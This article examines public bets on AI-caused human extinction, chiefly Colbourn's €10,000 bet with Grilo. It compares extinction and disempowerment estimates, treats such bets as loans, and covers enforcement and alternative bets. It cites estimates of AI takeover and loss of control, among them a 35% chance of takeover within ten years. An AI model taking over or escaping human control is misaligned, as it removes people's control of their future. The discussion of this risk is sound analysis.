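Many surveys ask about outcomes besides extinction. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Most respondents had also chosen to work on these dangers, which pushes the median up.

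Newer estimates of extinction itself are much higher than the tournament's. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had objected to Colbourn's global stop, put the risk within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, put the risk at 10–20%, with no deadline.

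| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, April 2024 | Extinction | Each year to 2027 | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2050 | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
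| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |

The yearly averages spread each risk evenly, although most of these people would probably expect it to rise as AI improves. Grilo's estimate is a hundred times lower than that of the tournament's forecasters and at least a hundred thousand times lower than Hubinger's. His yearly rate adds up to about eight in a million by 2100. That is within the middle 90% of the nonzero estimates that the tournament's forecasters and AI experts gave for extinction from AI by then, which ran from about one in a million to 37%.

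Short-term estimates are the most relevant to the bet. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on computing power Colbourn had cited, gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026, which would not necessarily lead to extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, recently put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply a roughly 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction. Greenblatt's estimate included extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

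Grilo suspects that people choose numbers between 1% and 99% for events they don't understand because that range covers nearly everything they deal with in daily life. The true probability could be many orders of magnitude lower. This is a good reason to be wary of a round 10%, but it is not a reason to choose one tiny number over another. Grilo also wrote that he did not think he had calibrated intuitions about rare events.

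### How his figure has changed

Two months before his exchange with Colbourn, Grilo had published a figure a hundred times higher. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* he put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.001% a year between 2025 and 2050. He started from the same mammal prior but multiplied it by ten instead of dividing, because a common cause of extinction is the arrival of a new species to which the old one hasn't adapted, and he thought advanced AI might be like that. Over 26 years his figure comes to 0.026%, almost exactly the tournament forecasters' estimate.

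His estimate has since fallen again. In a comment on *AI might kill everyone*, a post by a blogger who put the risk at 1 or 2%, Grilo guessed 10^-7 over ten years, or 10^-8 a year. He argued that people are much more resilient than other mammals because they live all over the world and are far less likely to die out from a changing climate or competition with another species. In February 2024, he had raised the estimate mainly because of competition from AI.

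Grilo said he would accept that the risk was much higher if AI killed a million people in one year, or if a quantitative model based on real data gave a high probability. The first test would be no use if Colbourn is right that the first AI disaster could kill everyone. The second is more reasonable, although a model of something that has never happened would depend largely on its author's assumptions. Without either, progress in AI has little effect on Grilo's estimate, which is based on mammals and went down while AI was improving quickly.

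### His later bets

Grilo mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, one that changes the economy gradually as people find uses for it. He expects AI to automate most software engineering by 2031 but is very sceptical that this will cause explosive economic growth. He therefore accepts much of Colbourn's prediction about AI doing engineers' work but disagrees about the consequences.

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) offered another $10,000 bet, adjusted for inflation. He would pay if a Metaculus question about superintelligence resolved clearly by the end of 2028, and would otherwise collect in January 2029. The question requires an AI that can match the best people at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport if it can design the robots. Grilo relied on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, conducted before most of the recent progress,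 in which the median respondent gave full automation of work a 20% chance by 2048.

A commenter called Pivocajs pointed out that the terms were poor for anyone who expected superintelligence to be fatal, because neither side would pay in advance. Grilo suggested a later deadline. Someone with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after a win would have an expected profit of 8% of the stake (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4). Grilo conceded that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough.

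On 19 May 2025 Grilo made a smaller bet with David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong track record, on whether unemployment in the United States would exceed 8% in 2027, up from 4% in 2024. Grilo would lose twice as much as he could win, so he needed a better than two-thirds chance of winning to profit on average. Manheim expected AI to advance sooner than Grilo did, but was also worried about a recession under President Trump's economic policies. Manheim thought the odds were close to fair and mostly wanted his pessimism on record. The result will be weak evidence about AI, because an ordinary recession could also push unemployment above 8%.

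Greenblatt proposed terms much closer to Colbourn's. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately and get back $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. The repayment included roughly 4.5% annual interest for five and a half years and a 20% premium. Greenblatt chose this milestone because he wanted the bet to settle while people could still intervene.

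Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings and he largely agreed with Greenblatt about software engineering. He also wanted a higher interest rate, since he expected stocks to return perhaps 10% a year over the next five years. At that rate $50,000 would grow to about $84,000, so he would have done better in stocks even if he had been certain of winning.

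## The dispute over whether bets on doom make sense

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, thought Colbourn had overpaid for the €10,000. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 at about 10.7% interest a year, given it to PauseAI and paid back about 15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman thought the market price of a bet like this was the price of a four-year personal loan.

Ryan Greenblatt had made the same argument under Colbourn's post in April 2024, before Colbourn and Grilo settled their terms. Nobody has to repay a loan if everyone is dead, so every loan is a bet on whether society will last until the repayment date. On this view, Grilo was another lender, and Colbourn should have taken his money only if other lenders charged more.

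### What the bet costs as a loan

The bet implies a real interest rate of 21% a year, found by solving (1 + r)^3.67 = 2. Lenders usually quote rates without adjusting for inflation. If prices keep rising at their recent pace and Colbourn owes about €22,300, the comparable rate is 24%.

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, which then cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. The table compares these rates with the bet, assuming the borrower pays everything at the end.

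| Source of €10,000 | Yearly rate before inflation | Owed after 3.67 years | Expected repayment if the risk of extinction is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 10% | €14,200 | €7,100 |
| Loan | 15% | €16,700 | €8,350 |
| Bet with Grilo | 24% | €22,300 | €11,150 |

Changing the risk of extinction changes all three expected repayments in the same proportion, so the bet is always the most expensive. Even someone who is 99% sure of doom should prefer the loan at 15% to the bet. This is why Stein-Perlman wrote, "No beliefs make this rational for Greg."

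That is a little too strong, because most personal loans require monthly payments. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* points out that the equivalent of a prepaid bet is a balloon loan, in which the borrower pays nothing until the end. On an ordinary loan at 15%, Colbourn would pay about €292 a month for 44 months, or €12,900 in all. If extinction came at a random time during those months, he would have paid half of that on average. Ignoring investment returns, the bet is cheaper than an ordinary loan if the risk of extinction is above about 60%. But crypto-backed loans usually have no fixed repayment schedule, so this exception doesn't help Colbourn much.

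Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argued that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to kill people or make them rich. Real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so they concluded that either the technology was further off than many people thought, or the markets were wrong and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately.

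Caplan has used the loan argument against pessimists in general. He wrote in 2026 that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a poor test of Colbourn's sincerity, because Colbourn saw a 50% chance that he would survive five years and have to live with the debts, and he wanted money for a campaign rather than for pleasure.

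### Colbourn's replies

Banks had refused to lend to Colbourn because he lacked a stable income. Crypto-backed loans would have to average 24% interest to cost as much as the bet, though he doubted they would be much cheaper. His better objection was that such loans put his collateral at risk.

Stein-Perlman had suggested another way to borrow. Someone with investments worth $2X could sell them, keep $X to spend, and reinvest the other $X along with $X of borrowed money, which would leave $2X in the market. Colbourn pointed out that a 50% fall in prices could wipe out the investor's stake. A commenter called Sasha answered that if borrowing was so risky, the bet was just a way of asking Grilo to carry the risk. That is fair, though Grilo is getting 21% a year in return.

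Colbourn also expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, and he valued early money for PauseAI at far more than double the same amount later. If he was right, raising money at 21% was worthwhile, but raising it at 15% would have been better. Neither argument is therefore a reason to choose Grilo over a cheaper lender.

Grilo gave a better defence, arguing that people in Colbourn's position should borrow from banks until the loan terms get as bad as those of the available bets, and then use both. By that argument, the bet could make sense for someone who had run out of cheaper credit, but Colbourn could still get crypto-backed loans.

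Another commenter, mlsbt, thought the bet might suit Colbourn if he valued Grilo's animal charities highly enough, since the interest would go to them rather than to a bank. Colbourn approved of the charities but said he would have gone ahead whatever Grilo planned to do with the winnings.

### Saving the repayment or spending it

Grilo would be safest if Colbourn locked the repayment away at the start, but then Colbourn would gain very little. If he had €20,000 to lock away in return for €10,000 for PauseAI, he could instead give PauseAI €10,000 of it directly. PauseAI would receive the same amount, and he would have €10,000 more if the world survived. Yudkowsky had raised this problem with Colbourn on X, and a commenter on Grilo's post was surprised that Colbourn did not accept it.

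Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was a 50% chance he would need it. That explains why he would have savings in 2028, but he could have made the donation from them.

Colbourn's expected investment returns are a better answer to this objection than to the loan argument. Suppose the €20,000 stays invested and grows by a factor of g after inflation. With the bet, Colbourn ends up with 20,000g − 20,000. If he instead donates €10,000 of his own money and invests the rest, he ends up with 10,000g. The bet leaves him richer if g is greater than 2, which is what he expected. But he described his strategy as high-risk, and such investments can have a high average return even if they usually do badly, so they give Grilo much less assurance of being paid than cash in a locked account would.

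If Colbourn spends the money and saves nothing, he may be unable to repay Grilo. Someone discussing a later proposal suggested giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to earn the money for repayment. Under Grilo's terms, Colbourn has only January 2028.

Sasha thought a sincere pessimist would also have little reason to pay. A selfish person who expects to die within four years would hardly care about a couple of years of bad reputation. An altruist who thinks more money might prevent extinction should spend everything on preventing it, and deal with the broken promise in the unlikely event that humanity survives. Sasha concluded that nobody who believed in imminent doom could accept such a bet in good faith.

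Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, which left a substantial chance of survival. He added that he would pay even if he were 90% sure of doom, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger. Earlier in the thread, he said that only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying.

Grilo had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk. He expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as it did in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. AI has advanced quickly since then, and Colbourn may well be more worried by the deadline. If he is alive in January 2028, he will have lost the bet, but he could still believe that AI is dangerous and that the money would do more good at PauseAI. Grilo is therefore relying more on Colbourn's honesty than on his own forecast.

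### Betting for publicity

Colbourn said he would count the bet as a win if the attention it drew led even one more person to take the near-term risk as seriously as he did. He wanted a large sum because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and he thought another small one would have less effect. A private loan would have brought PauseAI the same €10,000 without drawing a long comment thread.

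Colbourn had hoped to bet against an "e/acc", a supporter of effective accelerationism, which favours faster AI development. He thought a bet with someone who dismissed the danger entirely would send a stronger signal than one with Grilo, a fellow member of the effective altruism community.

One commenter thought it slightly bad to make a losing bet for publicity and present it as a test of beliefs, but credited Colbourn with being open about it. The commenter gave the more extreme example of the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who lost a bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Srinivasan had in effect agreed to pay $1 million for a bitcoin when he could have bought one for about $30,000. Colbourn denied that his bet was a losing one, citing his 50% chance of never having to pay and his expected returns.

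Publicity can greatly affect what the bet shows about Colbourn's beliefs. If the attention is worth V euros to him, he breaks even when 10,000 + V = (1 − p) × 20,000, where p is the probability of extinction. The break-even probability is 50% if V is zero, 25% if V is €5,000, and zero if V is €10,000. A campaigner who valued the publicity at €10,000 could therefore accept the bet without believing in doom.

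*Should you announce your bets publicly?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about several bets, including a seven-year loan at 15% that the parties presented as a bet on AI. The lender earned far more than the commercial rate, so making the loan revealed almost nothing about the lender's view of AI. Grilo's side of the bet with Colbourn has the same weakness, since his 60% threshold for payment was compatible with a risk of extinction well above one in ten million.

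The post recommends anonymous bets, with a trusted third party as judge if necessary, to remove the temptation to show off. A commenter replied that public actions always have mixed motives and that readers should just allow for them. Anonymity would also have taken away Grilo's main protection, which is that many people will know if Colbourn doesn't pay.

### Making Colbourn pay

Colbourn discussed several ways to guarantee payment, with Grilo and with others who offered to bet:

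- Reputation. He preferred this, saying that he valued his public reputation more than the money, and told Grilo to trash it if he didn't pay.
- A house as collateral. He offered this, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that the contract would probably not be enforceable.
- Escrow, in which a third party holds the money. Both sides have to trust the third party, and Colbourn can't use the money in the meantime.
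- A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money automatically. Both sides have to trust the code, and Colbourn would have to deposit much more than he owed in case the price of his cryptocurrency fell.

Escrow and smart contracts bring back the lock-up problem. A house would have been better in this respect because Colbourn could have pledged it and kept using it.

Jason, the commenter who had corrected Grilo's arithmetic, thought the house might work as collateral if the two men wrote an ordinary promissory note instead of calling the deal a bet. A mortgage would secure the note, and a single payment would be due in five years. The note would not need to mention extinction, because nobody would expect the borrower to repay if humanity had died out.

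Calling the deal a loan would create other difficulties. Even if a court did not reject it as gambling, the deal might break mortgage lending rules or carry an illegally high interest rate. Jason put the rate at about 14.4% for Colbourn's usual offer of double the money in five years, and the final terms with Grilo are steeper. He also warned that in many places it is hard to force the sale of someone's main home, so Grilo might have to wait until Colbourn chose to sell. He repeatedly advised them to see a lawyer.

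The published terms include no collateral or escrow. Colbourn said that making the payments as donations helped with trust.

### Later deals with Colbourn

In March 2025 a forum member, bruce (2025), described another approach in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to give back $7,500 in two instalments if enough people were still alive. A deed is a formal written promise that can bind someone to make a gift without getting anything in return, for example in English law. Presenting the deal as two gifts might therefore avoid some problems with gambling law. bruce hoped a template would help others make similar deals, but said it was the easiest option to hand and did not guarantee that a court would enforce it.

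The table sets this deal beside Grilo's bet and the one Caplan made in 2026. All the repayments rise with inflation.

| Other party | Paid first | Colbourn repays | Due | Survival condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, June 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | Colbourn or an heir is alive |
| bruce, March 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | More than 1 billion biological humans are alive |
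| Caplan, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | Biological humans are still living on Earth |

bruce described the odds as less favourable than Grilo's, and the total repayment is only 1.5 times the gift. But the first instalment came due after just sixteen months, so the implied real interest rate is again about 21%. The survival condition is better for Colbourn than Grilo's. If a catastrophe left him among half a billion survivors, he would owe Grilo but not bruce.

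The July 2026 instalment was the first real test of whether Colbourn would pay, since far more than a billion people were alive. Neither he nor bruce appears to have said publicly whether it was paid.

In Caplan, Colbourn finally found an opponent who dismisses the idea of extinction from AI, though the bet was for only $250. Caplan thought the shorter term made this bet much better for him than his bet with Yudkowsky. But he thought pessimists should see him as even more likely to lose this one, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

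### Betting on something other than extinction

The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen thought that neither side of a prepaid bet had coherent incentives, because of the lock-up problem. He proposed that pessimists instead bet on the passage of policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on data centres, a federal AI safety law or an agreement between the United States and China. A pessimist would then win money if the policy passed, which is when they would be most likely to live long enough to spend it. The other side would only have to doubt that the policy would pass, and wouldn't need a view about extinction.

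Suppose a contract pays $1 if a moratorium passes, and everyone agrees that the chance is 20%. A pessimist sees a 90% chance of being alive to spend the money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The pessimist breaks even buying at a price c when 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − c) = 0.8 × 0.5 × c, which makes c about 31 cents. Someone who ignores extinction would sell for anything above 20 cents. At 25 cents both expect to gain, and neither has to trust the other until 2028 if an exchange holds the stakes.

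One reply to Lermen pointed out that such bets could mislead people who use betting market prices as forecasts. In this example, pessimists could push the price of a 20% event up to 31 cents. The price would then reflect both the chance of a moratorium and the buyers' fear of extinction, and an outsider couldn't easily separate the two.

Another commenter doubted that pessimists would know which side to take. If they want money to reduce the risk, it is worth little when excellent policies have passed or when nothing is close to passing, and most in cases between the two. Lermen answered that he meant money for pessimists to spend on themselves, which makes the proposal simpler but less useful to someone like Colbourn, who wanted to fund a campaign. A third commenter noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium ties up $100 that could have supported the campaign for it, and offers whoever takes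 the other side $100 if the campaign fails.

Other commenters rejected the demand for bets altogether. One thought even a perfect financial instrument would not change the critics' minds about AI risk. Another quoted a question about whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't make extreme financial decisions.

Bets on economic growth also don't require anyone to collect after extinction. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, made on X in August. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. His side would win $240,000 or lose $60,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

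The five wrote careful rules for measuring the result. They compare output with its earlier peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. They were less strict about payment, which depends on reputation alone, with no escrow.

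Even from these odds, it is hard to infer what the bettors believe. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* had already objected to a similar bet because an extra dollar is worth less when everyone is getting rich. If a dollar is worth half as much after explosive growth, MacAskill's side needs a 33% chance of winning to break even, rather than 20%.

The growth bet is also an incomplete substitute for a bet on doom. If AI killed everyone before growth appeared in the official figures, nobody would collect. If growth surged, Grilo would still put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and Colbourn would still put it near 90%, and the bet would not help decide between their estimates.
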